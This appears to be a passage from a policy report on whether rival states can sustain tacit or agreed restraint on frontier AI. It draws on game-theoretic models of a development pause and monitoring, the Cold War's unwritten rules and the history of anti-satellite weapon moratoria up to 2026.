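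Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. He never backed up the claim, and the US Air Force, believing it was behind, pressed for more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the Sputnik satellite publicly demonstrated that the two countries were close, which also drove Washington to speed up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases do not test it, and nobody can measure how decisive an AI race would be.

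This means that publishing test results or showing off new AI models could make a close race between the United States and China worse. But the model does not count against sharing evidence that a rival is keeping to a limit, because it contains no limit to keep.

### How long a cheated state has to respond

Retaliation can still deter cheating if the other state has time to act. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models this response window, the time a state has to react to a rival's secret advance before it is too late. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used as his example a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

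The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. Both are moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

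Diffusion fades as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If the leader stops, the follower therefore takes 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its original lag. When research speeds are constant, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is

(1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u,

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. If diffusion contributes 3.9 times as much, the ratio is about 2. If the follower copies nothing, the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead buys only six months.

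If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling the compute used for research only doubles the speed of research, so the speed at which each country could do research doubles every year. A secret project would therefore move faster the later it started. The follower would look as far behind as ever from outside, but it would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after a year, and 5.7 months if it started after two years.

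Gan then asks when monitoring could deter such a project. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1.0, and a secret advance that the rival fails to answer is worth 3.2. A country that holds back while its rival advances gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the project in time, it restarts development and both countries are back in a race. Restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, and successful cheating is worth 2.2 more. Cheating is therefore unattractive if its chance of success is below 1.5/2.2, or 68%, so a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it.

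The shorter the window, the more intensive the monitoring must be to reach 32%, and neither country will accept a monitoring cost above the 1.5 it gains from restraint. Under Gan's cost assumption, the required monitoring costs exactly 1.5 when the window is 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause, after which cooperation is no longer worthwhile.

| Version of the example | Last date at which cooperation can hold |
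|---|---|
| Baseline | month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | month 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | month 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month advance is decisive | month 12.4 |

With cheaper monitoring, the limit falls at month 31.8 because Gan set the pause at 36 months. After month 31.8, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Before these dates, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because a race remains an equilibrium throughout.

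These dates depend on Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. He chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and the follower's lag and catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. He also assumed that overtaking a paused leader is decisive, but in his own scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the leader and the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, after the pause ends. Cheating then helps the follower only if a temporary lead is useful in itself. The more general finding, that a pause becomes harder to keep as compute grows, depends less on these choices. It assumes that the countries keep buying chips during the pause, so a limit that also slowed the growth of compute would last longer.

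A more dangerous technology does not always make cooperation easier. A race has a 40% chance of catastrophe in the game and an 80% chance in Gan's simulation of the same scenario. At 80%, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race, even if the follower cheated. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Danger here weakens the punishment for cheating as well as the temptation to cheat, whereas in the worked example with the prize of 100 it only reduced the temptation.

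All this concerns an agreement with inspectors, declared chips and an end date. Tacit restraint has none of these. In Gan's model, if nobody is monitoring, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so an entirely unmonitored pause would fail at once. But rivals can monitor each other without an agreement, using their own satellites, signals intelligence and other tools, which arms controllers call national technical means.

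The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how good those tools would have to be. At the start of the pause, American intelligence would need a 32% chance of discovering a secret Chinese project within 12 months. Two years later it would need the same chance within 5.7 months, so it would have to find such projects about twice as fast. If China had as much compute as the United States, the window would be 4.4 months even at the start of the pause. Cost would probably matter less than in Gan's game, since the two governments spy on each other anyway. Accuracy would matter more, because Gan's inspectors make only true findings and publish them, while an intelligence agency may be unsure what a data centre is doing or unwilling to reveal how it knows. On these numbers, a tacit pause between unequal rivals might survive for a while, but it would need steadily better intelligence to last.

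### Could fear of sabotage impose restraint?

A cheated state could try to sabotage its rival's project instead of restarting its own research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that great powers will do this before they accept a large disadvantage in AI, because a rival's superintelligence would threaten their survival whether or not the rival controlled it. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back because it expected the other to disable any project that went too far.

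This restraint would require no treaty or trust, and it would directly address the problem of a permanent win. In the example with the prize of 100, a state with a 30% chance of winning outright would cheat. If its rival could wreck half of all such projects in time, that chance would drop to 15%, below the 19% threshold, and the state would do better to keep the limit.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how threats might escalate from cyberattacks and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. The standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can damage it. The two sides could deliberately increase both abilities, but that would mean leaving their own projects somewhat exposed, which few governments or companies would like.

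If they protected their projects instead, the standoff could become more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that once a project can withstand cyberattacks and other sabotage, rivals can only threaten it with missile strikes. A government might not believe that its rival would bomb a data centre, or might believe it and strike first. Katzke and Futerman share the expectation that rivals would attack, but they see such attacks as a route to war between great powers. Experts disagree about how likely an attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Zachary Burdette's team at RAND at the low end. If attacks are unlikely, the threat will not deter much.

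Sabotage may also become routine rather than just a threat. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet both sides sabotage each other. Adding repeated rounds, AI-enabled "wonder weapons" or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry even less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds risks that both countries share and that build up over time, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

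Another approach is to make losing the race less disastrous. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should become more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. The paper does not propose this as a way to slow AI down, but a state that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to race out of fear and could still retaliate afterwards.

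## What unwritten rules did the superpowers keep in the Cold War?

Game theory can show when restraint would benefit a government, but not whether hostile governments have ever sustained it for long. The best-known case is the Cold War. For more than 40 years the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other and backed opposite sides in other countries' wars, yet never went to war with each other. The American historian John Lewis Gaddis called this the "long peace" in a 1986 article. He thought it rested partly on unwritten rules, and he inferred five of them from the two governments' behavior.

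### Gaddis's five rules

The superpowers generally respected each other's spheres of influence. Paul Keal's *Unspoken rules and superpower dominance* (1983) defines such a sphere as a definite region where one outside power has predominant influence and limits the freedom of the states inside it. The United States stayed out when Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 and occupied Czechoslovakia in 1968. The Soviet Union likewise did little for Guatemala's left-wing government, which the CIA helped to overthrow in 1954. *Stabilizing Great-Power Rivalries* (Mazarr, Charap and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Latin American communists appealed repeatedly for help, but the Soviet Union sent only one shipment of obsolete weapons. The main exception was Cuba, where the Soviet Union gained an ally 90 miles from Florida and installed nuclear missiles in 1962.

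Gaddis also found that the two sides avoided fighting each other directly. When the Soviet Union blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin in 1948, the Western powers flew in supplies instead of sending an armed convoy, and Soviet forces did not shoot the planes down. Soviet and American pilots did fight over Korea for more than two years, but in secret.

Both governments treated nuclear weapons as a last resort. The United States accepted a stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using them, and the Soviet Union did not use them in Afghanistan. American leaders sometimes talked as if no such rule existed. In March 1955, during a crisis over islands near the Chinese coast, President Eisenhower said he saw no reason why nuclear weapons shouldn't be used on military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". NATO also planned to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing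 a conventional war in Europe.

Another rule was to tolerate arrangements that made little sense, as long as they were predictable. West Berlin was a Western enclave deep inside East Germany, and the United States kept a naval base at Guantánamo Bay in communist Cuba. Changing either arrangement looked more dangerous than leaving it alone. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev tested this rule in 1958, when he gave the Western powers six months to take their troops out of West Berlin, but he let the deadline pass.

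Finally, neither side tried to topple the other's leaders. Moscow did not exploit the Watergate scandal, and Washington did not exploit the deaths of three Soviet leaders between 1982 and 1985. This rule is perhaps the weakest of the five. The Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that Moscow had him offer secret help to Hubert Humphrey's presidential campaign in 1968, and that Humphrey declined. In 1983 Ronald Reagan signed a directive that made it American policy to encourage political change inside the Soviet Union.

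None of the five rules limited what either side could build. The American stockpile reached about 31,000 nuclear warheads in the 1960s and the Soviet one about 40,000 in the 1980s. This fits Schelling's observation that tacit limits mostly concerned the use of weapons.

### How the two sides learned the limits

Governments learned these limits mainly through confrontations. In July 1961, as Khrushchev again threatened the Western position in Berlin, President Kennedy promised on television to defend West Berlin and the routes to it. He made no similar promise about the east of the city. Three weeks later East Germany began to build the Berlin Wall along the edge of its own sector. Washington protested but left the wall standing, and Kennedy told an aide that a wall was better than a war. In October a quarrel over border checks brought American and Soviet tanks face to face at Checkpoint Charlie.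 After a private exchange between the two leaders, the Soviet tanks pulled back a few yards, the American tanks did the same, and both sides left.

A government could also teach its rival a rule by accident. During the Hungarian uprising, American officials sent Moscow reassuring signals, hoping it would accept a neutral Hungary. Mazarr and colleagues suggest that these signals may instead have convinced Soviet leaders that the United States would do nothing if they invaded.

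The superpowers learned their most dangerous lesson in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would risk to keep nuclear missiles out of the Caribbean. Coding, decoding and translating a message could take four hours, so Khrushchev broadcast his final offer over the radio. The two governments set up a hotline the following year.

To settle the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Khrushchev removed the Soviet missiles and Kennedy said publicly that the United States would not invade Cuba. Kennedy also promised privately to withdraw American missiles from Turkey, which neither government disclosed at the time. In 1970 American spy planes photographed what looked like a base for Soviet submarines at Cienfuegos, on the Cuban coast. Washington objected, the Soviet Union stopped work, and both confirmed that the 1962 understanding still held. It now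 covered submarine bases as well, although neither government had signed an agreement.

### What a written agreement added

In June 1973 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, which committed both countries to avoid military confrontations and to consult urgently if a nuclear war seemed possible. Moscow had originally proposed that the two countries promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. Washington refused, because NATO relied on the threat to use them against a Soviet invasion, so the two sides settled on general principles. Henry Kissinger, who negotiated the text for Nixon, thought it was of little use.

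Its first test came four months later, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Brezhnev proposed that the superpowers send troops to Egypt together, and warned that he might otherwise act alone. The United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces. The crisis soon passed, but the two governments had also negotiated an end to the Cuban crisis without such an agreement. The confrontation damaged confidence in the talks on limiting nuclear arms, according to Mazarr and colleagues.

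The episode supports Schelling's view that governments can keep limits they would never admit to. Writing this one down only made it vaguer.

### The air war that neither side admitted

The political scientist Austin Carson makes the most detailed case for tacit cooperation through silence in his book *Secret Wars* (2018). His central example is the Korean War. In November 1950, American pilots near the Chinese border began to meet fast Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters, many of them flown by Soviet pilots. The historian Kathryn Weathersby described in an interview with American RadioWorks how Moscow tried to hide their role. The pilots wore Chinese uniforms, flew planes with Chinese markings and had orders to speak Korean over the radio. They also had to stay away from territory held by United Nations forces, where a crash would have given them away.

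The disguise did not fool the Americans for long. US Air Force linguists in Seoul listened to Soviet radio frequencies, one of them recalled in American Heritage. By early 1952 the CIA was reporting that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part in the war and flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions, according to *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, Winter-Levy's (2019) review of Carson's book. An American reporter confirmed their presence in 1951, but both governments denied it, according to Korean War Educator. The US Air Force's official history still suggested in 1983 that the pilots had been Chinese, The Washington Times (2003) reported.

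Carson argues that Washington helped Moscow keep its part in the fighting secret because both governments feared a wider war, which they thought could start in two ways. First, if Americans had learned that Russians were killing their pilots, hawks would have demanded retaliation, perhaps against the MiGs' airfields in China, which Washington had put off limits to its own bombers. Second, the two governments might have misread each other. By fighting in disguise, Moscow showed that it was prepared to defend its interests but did not want an open confrontation. Washington kept quiet, which showed that it had understood.

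Carson compares this to a theatre, where actors can drop their roles backstage as long as the audience does not see. The audience here was the public at home. His earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), describes secrecy as a way for enemies to set limits in war that they can keep.

Washington may have had other motives for staying silent, such as concealing how well it could listen to Soviet radio. But Carson can also draw on declassified records. Winter-Levy describes some in which American policymakers anticipated the losses that covert Soviet and Chinese forces would inflict, and then tracked those losses. Winter-Levy is less sure that governments could still keep such a secret, now that anyone can buy satellite images and soldiers carry smartphones. Carson expects more "open secrets", which everyone knows about but no government acknowledges.

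Silence was useful in Korea because the reaction to a breach was more dangerous than the breach itself. The Soviet pilots made the air war harder for the United States, but they could not win the wider rivalry. A limit on developing a technology is different, because a state that breaks it in secret may gain the advantage the limit was meant to prevent, and a rival that noticed and kept quiet would be helping it do so.

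### Telling a rule from a coincidence

Regular behaviour does not prove that a rule exists. Cohen (1981), in *International politics*, placed tacit understandings at the least explicit end of a scale that also includes treaties. For Keal, unspoken rules consisted of what governments had come to expect of each other. Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so the best evidence often comes when a state breaks the pattern. A state that hides its actions, or apologises for them, probably believes that it has broken a rule. The Soviet disguises in Korea are evidence of this kind. So is an incident in October 1950, when two American jets attacked an airfield inside the Soviet Union. The US government called it a navigational error and offered to pay for the damage.

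The rule about spheres of influence is harder to establish. Gaddis conceded that each superpower exploited openings in the other's sphere when it thought the other could not or would not restore control. The United States helped Yugoslavia after it broke with Moscow, and the Soviet Union embraced Cuba after its revolution. A state that recognised no rule and simply avoided fights it might lose would have behaved in much the same way. In 1953 the US National Security Council described an obstacle rather than a rule when it concluded that only Soviet consent or an "unacceptable war" could end Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

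Nuclear restraint also had several possible causes. When the Korean War began, the United States had roughly 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had only a few, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain American restraint. American commanders doubted that Korea offered good targets and wanted to save the bombs for a war in Europe, and the British were alarmed by the idea of using them. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald has argued that a moral taboo also held American leaders back. Several of these reasons probably applied at once, with their importance changing over the years.

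Gaddis proposed his five rules without most of the Soviet evidence. In *The New Cold War History* (1998), he acknowledged that until the end of the 1980s historians could determine the motives of only some of the major actors. The rules were therefore partly guesses about leaders' beliefs, based on their actions.

### Did the rules keep the peace?

Even Gaddis gave the rules only part of the credit. He also pointed to nuclear weapons, the spy satellites that each side let the other operate, and the division of power between two large states. With only two, each knew who its main enemy was, and neither depended on an ally so heavily that it had to follow that ally into a war.

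*The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, by the political scientist John Mueller, disputes the view of many strategists that nuclear weapons were enough to prevent war between the superpowers. Mueller argued that the memory of the Second World War would have deterred both sides even without them, and that both were fairly content with what they had gained from that war. In his analogy, a jump from the fiftieth floor is more frightening than a jump from the fifth, but few people who enjoy life would try either. He later widened the argument in *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth* (2020), which credits a growing aversion to war for the decline of wars between states. Exhaustion must also have mattered in the 1940s, when the Soviet Union had just lost about 27 million people, but it cannot explain the restraint of the 1980s.

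A single case cannot separate these explanations, since the superpowers had nuclear weapons, bad memories and a two-sided contest at the same time. Still, a frightened government has a reason to stop but may need rules to know where. The worst crises came over Berlin and Cuba, where the two sides disagreed about what each was entitled to, rather than over Hungary, where they hardly disagreed. This is some evidence that clear limits helped, though the argument is partly circular, because historians identify the limits by looking at what caused crises.

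Luck also helped the superpowers avoid nuclear war. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and a fellow officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system showed five American missiles approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported the warning as a false alarm. An understanding between the two governments could do little to prevent either incident.

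In *中国强大,则“长和平”可期*, an essay on China's rise, Zhou Bo, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also thinks the superpowers owed their long peace more to luck than to intention. He adds that the United States and China have not fought each other directly since the Korean War, which he counts as a separate long peace.

### Who paid for the long peace

Much of the harm fell on other countries. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, most of them Koreans and Vietnamese. Because the superpowers respected each other's spheres of influence, Hungarians and Czechs could expect no rescue. O'Rourke and Shifrinson (2022) argue that weaker states sometimes benefited from a sphere, since American dominance of the Western Hemisphere had earlier helped to protect newly independent countries from European conquest. Hoffmann (1987), in *Superpower Ethics*, accepted that the superpowers'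 rules preserved order but judged them ethically flawed and unstable. According to The Wilson Quarterly, American hawks complained that the unwritten rules favoured Moscow by restraining the West while communist influence spread.

The rules may have pushed the rivalry into poorer countries. Because the superpowers were afraid to fight each other directly, they competed where the risk of nuclear war seemed lower. They kept doing so in the 1970s, when relations were at their warmest. Mazarr and colleagues found that neither side felt able to stop, and that Soviet leaders thought they could relax tensions with Washington while expanding their influence elsewhere. Soviet involvement in sub-Saharan Africa, Yemen and Afghanistan then turned many in the US Congress against arms control.

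## Why did restraint on anti-satellite weapons hold, and why did it weaken?

The Cold War's unwritten rules mostly left the superpowers free to build weapons, but anti-satellite weapons were a partial exception. Both countries could have built large numbers of them, but neither did. In that respect, anti-satellite weapons resemble frontier AI more than spheres of influence do, because a limit on AI would probably also have to restrict what countries build.

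A government can refrain from attacking satellites, from keeping weapons ready to attack them, or from testing such weapons, and the record on each is different. No country has deliberately destroyed another's satellite. During the Cold War, the superpowers kept only a few dedicated weapons ready, all of them crude. Tests stopped and started several times, and since 2007 four countries have each shot down a satellite of their own.

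### How spy satellites became acceptable

In 1950 a RAND report warned that the United States could not keep spy satellites secret for long, so it would have to make them politically acceptable. Moscow would see them as a violation of its sovereignty, although at first they would fly too high for it to shoot down. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner's *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, President Eisenhower therefore wanted the first American satellite to be scientific, even though a military one would have been ready sooner.

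The delay allowed the Soviet Union to launch Sputnik first, in October 1957. This embarrassed the US government, but Sputnik passed over other countries without their permission. Donald Quarles, a defence official, told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally helped the United States by establishing that space was free to all.

Soviet officials at first denounced spying from satellites as illegal, but Nikita Khrushchev was more relaxed in private. In May 1960, shortly after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, French president Charles de Gaulle asked him about the cameras on a Soviet satellite that passed over France. Khrushchev replied that he objected to aeroplanes, not satellites. Three months later the United States launched its first successful photographic spy satellite. Later treaties formalised much of what both sides already tolerated. The Outer Space Treaty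 of 1967 gave every country the right to use space, and the arms agreements of 1972 prohibited interference with the satellites and other national technical means that each side used to check compliance.

### Crude weapons and a misread pause

The United States carried out the first anti-satellite test in 1959, when a missile launched from a bomber passed within 20 miles of an American satellite, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985), a study for the US Congress. Missiles were not yet accurate enough to hit a satellite, so the early weapons relied on nuclear explosions, which could also damage the attacker's own satellites. In the Starfish Prime test of July 1962, the United States set off a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific and damaged at least six satellites, four of them American.

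From 1964 the US Air Force maintained a nuclear-armed anti-satellite system on Johnston Island in the Pacific, mainly to defend against any nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union might put in orbit. The system was not very practical, because the missiles were in California and the Air Force would have had to fly them to the island before using them (*Blunt arrows*, The Space Review, 2005).

President Kennedy's officials also wanted both sides to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Because the US military did not want a legal ban, they tried hinting at a mutual limit instead. According to Gallagher and Sankaran's *Minimizing the Negative Effects of Advances in Military-Relevant Space Capabilities*, an American official raised the idea with Soviet counterparts in October 1962, but they rejected it because they assumed he meant an older Western proposal that covered ballistic missiles and required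 inspections. A year later, Raymond Garthoff of the State Department explained that the United States meant only weapons placed in orbit or stationed in space, and would rely on its own intelligence to check compliance. The Soviet government then agreed. The two governments made parallel statements in 1963, and the Outer Space Treaty later turned these into law. The treaty did not ban anti-satellite weapons, which both countries were working on.

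In 1968 the Soviet Union began testing an interceptor that entered its target's orbit, moved close and exploded, spraying the target with shrapnel. President Nixon's officials did not think this primitive weapon required an American equivalent. They made US satellites harder to attack and funded a little research on a non-nuclear weapon, so that the United States could catch up if it had to. The political scientist Steven Weber called this approach "contingent restraint", meaning that the United States would keep its own programme small as long as the Soviet Union did the same.

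In 1970 the Pentagon put the Johnston Island system on standby for military and economic reasons. Some officials hoped Moscow would take this as an invitation to hold back too. The Soviet tests stopped in 1971, and American officials concluded that their tacit bargaining had worked.

The Soviet pause in testing was probably not a response to American restraint. Gallagher and Sankaran cite a 1972 Soviet military appraisal that still described the Johnston Island system as active, along with another American weapon that Washington had already cancelled. Moscow had apparently missed the American signal and stopped testing for some other reason, so Washington got the outcome it wanted by coincidence. Mistaking a coincidence for a bargain can do damage later, because a government will feel cheated when a rival that never knew of the bargain changes course. When Soviet tests resumed in 1976, President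 Ford's administration interpreted them as a rejection of mutual restraint.

### The talks of 1978–79

Ford approved a new American anti-satellite weapon in January 1977, two days before he left office. Judging by the declassified documents in The Space Review's *To attack or deter?*, the main reason was that the Soviet Union had started to use satellites to find American warships for its ships and submarines to attack with long-range missiles, rather than anger at the Soviet tests. A National Security Council panel wanted to be able to destroy a few of these satellites in a crisis or a war, and concluded that this need was not directly related to the Soviet interceptor. Ford's national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, told him that an American weapon would do nothing to help American satellites survive.

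President Carter kept the US anti-satellite programme going, partly to pressure Moscow, and tried to negotiate a ban. American and Soviet delegations met in Helsinki, Bern and Vienna between June 1978 and June 1979, and the Soviet Union suspended its tests during the talks. The two sides agreed on some basic points, such as not attacking each other's satellites in peacetime.

The main difficulty in the talks was that the Soviet interceptor was ready for use and the American one had never flown. A short moratorium would have stopped Soviet tests while American engineers kept working on the ground, and a permanent one might have left the United States behind for good. Some American officials also wanted a weapon whatever the Soviets did, and they made sure the US negotiating position did not rule one out. The talks never resumed after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979.

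### Andropov's moratorium and the ban in Congress

The Soviet Union resumed testing, and held its last test of the Cold War in June 1982. On 18 August 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told a group of visiting US senators that his country would not be the first to put an anti-satellite weapon into space, as long as other countries also refrained. The Soviet ambassador Issraelyan (1983) passed the announcement to the UN's disarmament negotiators in *Letter Dated 25 August 1983 Addressed to the Chairman of the Committee*, which described the step as a unilateral moratorium and expressed hope that the United States would follow.

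The Soviet moratorium was a reciprocal unilateral measure, but it was loosely worded. It promised that the Soviet Union would not be the "first" to put anti-satellite weapons in space, although the country had been sending interceptors into orbit since 1968. The promise also fitted the American weapon badly, because that was a small missile that an F-15 would fire from high altitude and that would hit its target without entering orbit. The moratorium did not require Moscow to scrap its existing interceptors. Andropov offered to scrap them under a separate treaty, but the Reagan administration refused to negotiate on the Soviet draft. It argued that a ban would be hard to verify and that the United States needed a way to attack Soviet targeting satellites. A ban would also have hampered Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield based partly in space.

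Congress disagreed, and used its control of funding to restrict testing. It allowed up to three tests against objects in space from March 1985, on condition that Reagan first certified that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits. He certified this on 20 August, and on 13 September a missile from an F-15 destroyed an ageing American research satellite. Andropov had implied that the Soviet Union would end its moratorium if the Americans started testing, but his successors did not resume tests.

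In December 1985 Congress banned further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviet Union also refrained. Peace Magazine (1986) called the result in effect a freeze, and reported that the Pentagon hoped to get around the ban by aiming the weapon at a star. In April 1986 a Soviet news agency warned that Moscow would end its moratorium if the United States hit another target in space, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Make a 'Star Wars' Threat of Own*. Each side's restraint now depended on the other's. Neither government had signed an agreement, and the United States held back only because Congress had overruled the president.

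By 1988 the administration had given up on the tests. The House of Representatives then rejected a permanent ban by 205 votes to 197, as the Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* reported. Congress was only one reason the weapon failed. *Blunt arrows* says its estimated cost rose from $500 million to $5.3 billion by 1985, and quotes a secret directive from October 1986 in which Reagan admitted that support had eroded because of its "relatively high cost and limited capability". Earlier that year, however, a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1986) had blamed many of the programme's problems on the test ban. Both explanations could be true, since engineers take longer to fix a weapon they cannot test.

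### Did the moratorium protect a Soviet lead?

American conservatives thought the moratorium was a trap. The Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984) argued that Moscow was trying to stop the United States from catching up. The Soviet Union had tested its interceptor at least 18 times, while the United States had not yet tested its new missile in space, so a halt would leave only the Soviet Union with a proven weapon. It also cited reports that Soviet forces were jamming the American satellites that monitored Soviet missile tests, which a ban on testing interceptors would not have prevented. The White House was still making the first argument three years later, when *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* (1987) complained that the Soviets had "the world's only operational ASAT".

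A freeze tends to favour whoever is ahead when it starts, and Fearon expected such lopsided limits to be hard to enforce. But the Soviet lead gave little military advantage. The Soviet interceptor had only two known launch pads, and its rocket could not reach the high orbits of the most important American early-warning and communications satellites. George Brown, the California congressman who led the campaign for the ban, argued that the United States would be worse off if further tests allowed the Soviets to improve a crude weapon. The American missile also hit a satellite once, in September 1985, which weakened the claim that the ban left the United States with nothing.

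Another objection is that there was little to restrain. According to *Blunt arrows*, the Outer Space Treaty mostly banned things neither superpower wanted to do. A nuclear bomb in orbit, for example, spends most of its time out of range of its target. Anti-satellite weapons may have been similar. After the Johnston Island system closed in the 1970s, the United States had no anti-satellite weapon for years, and Air Force leaders were never very keen on the F-15 missile. But some US officials did want the weapons. Ford's panel called the need for one "urgent", and the Reagan administration spent years fighting Congress for permission to test.

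### How the pause ended

After September 1985, more than 21 years passed before any country destroyed another satellite in orbit. Then four countries each destroyed one of their own.

| Year | Country | Altitude | Trackable fragments | How long the debris lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | China | 850 km | 3,527 | Some of it for centuries |
| 2008 | United States | 240 km | 174 | The last piece came down after 20 months |
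| 2019 | India | 283 km | About 130 | 90% came down within 13 months |
| 2021 | Russia | 480 km | About 1,500 | Years |

When China tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2007, it relied on satellites far less than the United States did, and it had taken no part in the Cold War understandings. American policy may also have encouraged the test. President George W. Bush had withdrawn the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and in 2006 his administration made it official policy to oppose new legal limits on American activities in space.

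The United States said it shot down its own satellite in 2008 because the satellite was falling to Earth with a tank of toxic fuel. Whatever the motive, a Navy ship used an interceptor designed for missile defence, which showed that a country with good missile defences also has an anti-satellite weapon. India's test was probably a message to China, and by then restraint between two countries was no longer enough.

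In April 2022 the United States pledged not to carry out any more destructive anti-satellite tests with missiles launched from Earth. One strength of this limit is that everyone can tell when a country breaks it. Bateman (2021) had argued in *Restraint, Not Superiority, in Space* that a moratorium on tests that create debris was verifiable because nobody can hide the debris. More than 30 other countries made the same pledge. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to refrain from such tests. China and Russia voted against, and India abstained.

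The United States gave up little by making the pledge, because it had already shown twice that it could destroy a satellite. The pledge was also narrow. At UN talks in July 2026, some states complained that a limit on tests did not cover the development, deployment or use of weapons, or weapons based in space, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destructive Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* (2026). Congress has never written American restraint into law, so a president could abandon it, according to the Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome*.

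Restraint on deployment has since openly broken down. On 14 September 2026, US Air Force Secretary Troy Meink said that the United States had weapons in orbit, the first time it had admitted this, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026). China tested a weapon in orbit in October. Trevithick and Altman (2026) reported in *Pentagon “Aware” Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test* that the Pentagon confirmed the test on 1 December, and that President Trump told reporters the same day that the United States tested weapons in space too. That week, Russia told the United Nations that it would stop reporting its military satellites after about 50 years of doing so, according to Gohd (2026) in *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*.

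Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said that China had tried to conceal its test, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026). Such concealment would be weak evidence of a tacit rule, unlike the Soviet disguises in Korea. China may only have wanted to keep a military secret, and the United States did not admit to having its own orbital weapons until September.

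### Which explanations fit the record?

Fear of nuclear war probably did the most to prevent actual attacks on satellites. Michael Krepon, an American arms control expert, discusses this explanation in *Space and nuclear deterrence*, published in The Space Review. Both superpowers used satellites to watch for missile launches and to communicate with their nuclear forces, so an attack on them could have looked like the start of a nuclear war. But Krepon concedes that this fear does not explain why anti-satellite tests were so rare. The superpowers regularly tested nuclear weapons, although the stakes were just as high.

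The United States needed satellites to command its forces all over the world, while the Soviet Union could do more with cables and radio on its own territory. This dependence gave Washington a good reason not to start a war in space, but it also made American satellites more tempting targets. Gallagher and Sankaran describe a further problem that Ash Carter, later US defence secretary, noticed in 1985. If satellites are safe from attack, governments will use them for more threatening purposes, and their rivals will then want weapons to destroy them. The American programme of 1977 began this way, and something similar may be happening now. In September 2026 the head of the US Space Force said that its weapons in orbit could defend American forces against "space-enabled attacks", which suggests that the targets include satellites that help an enemy to aim.

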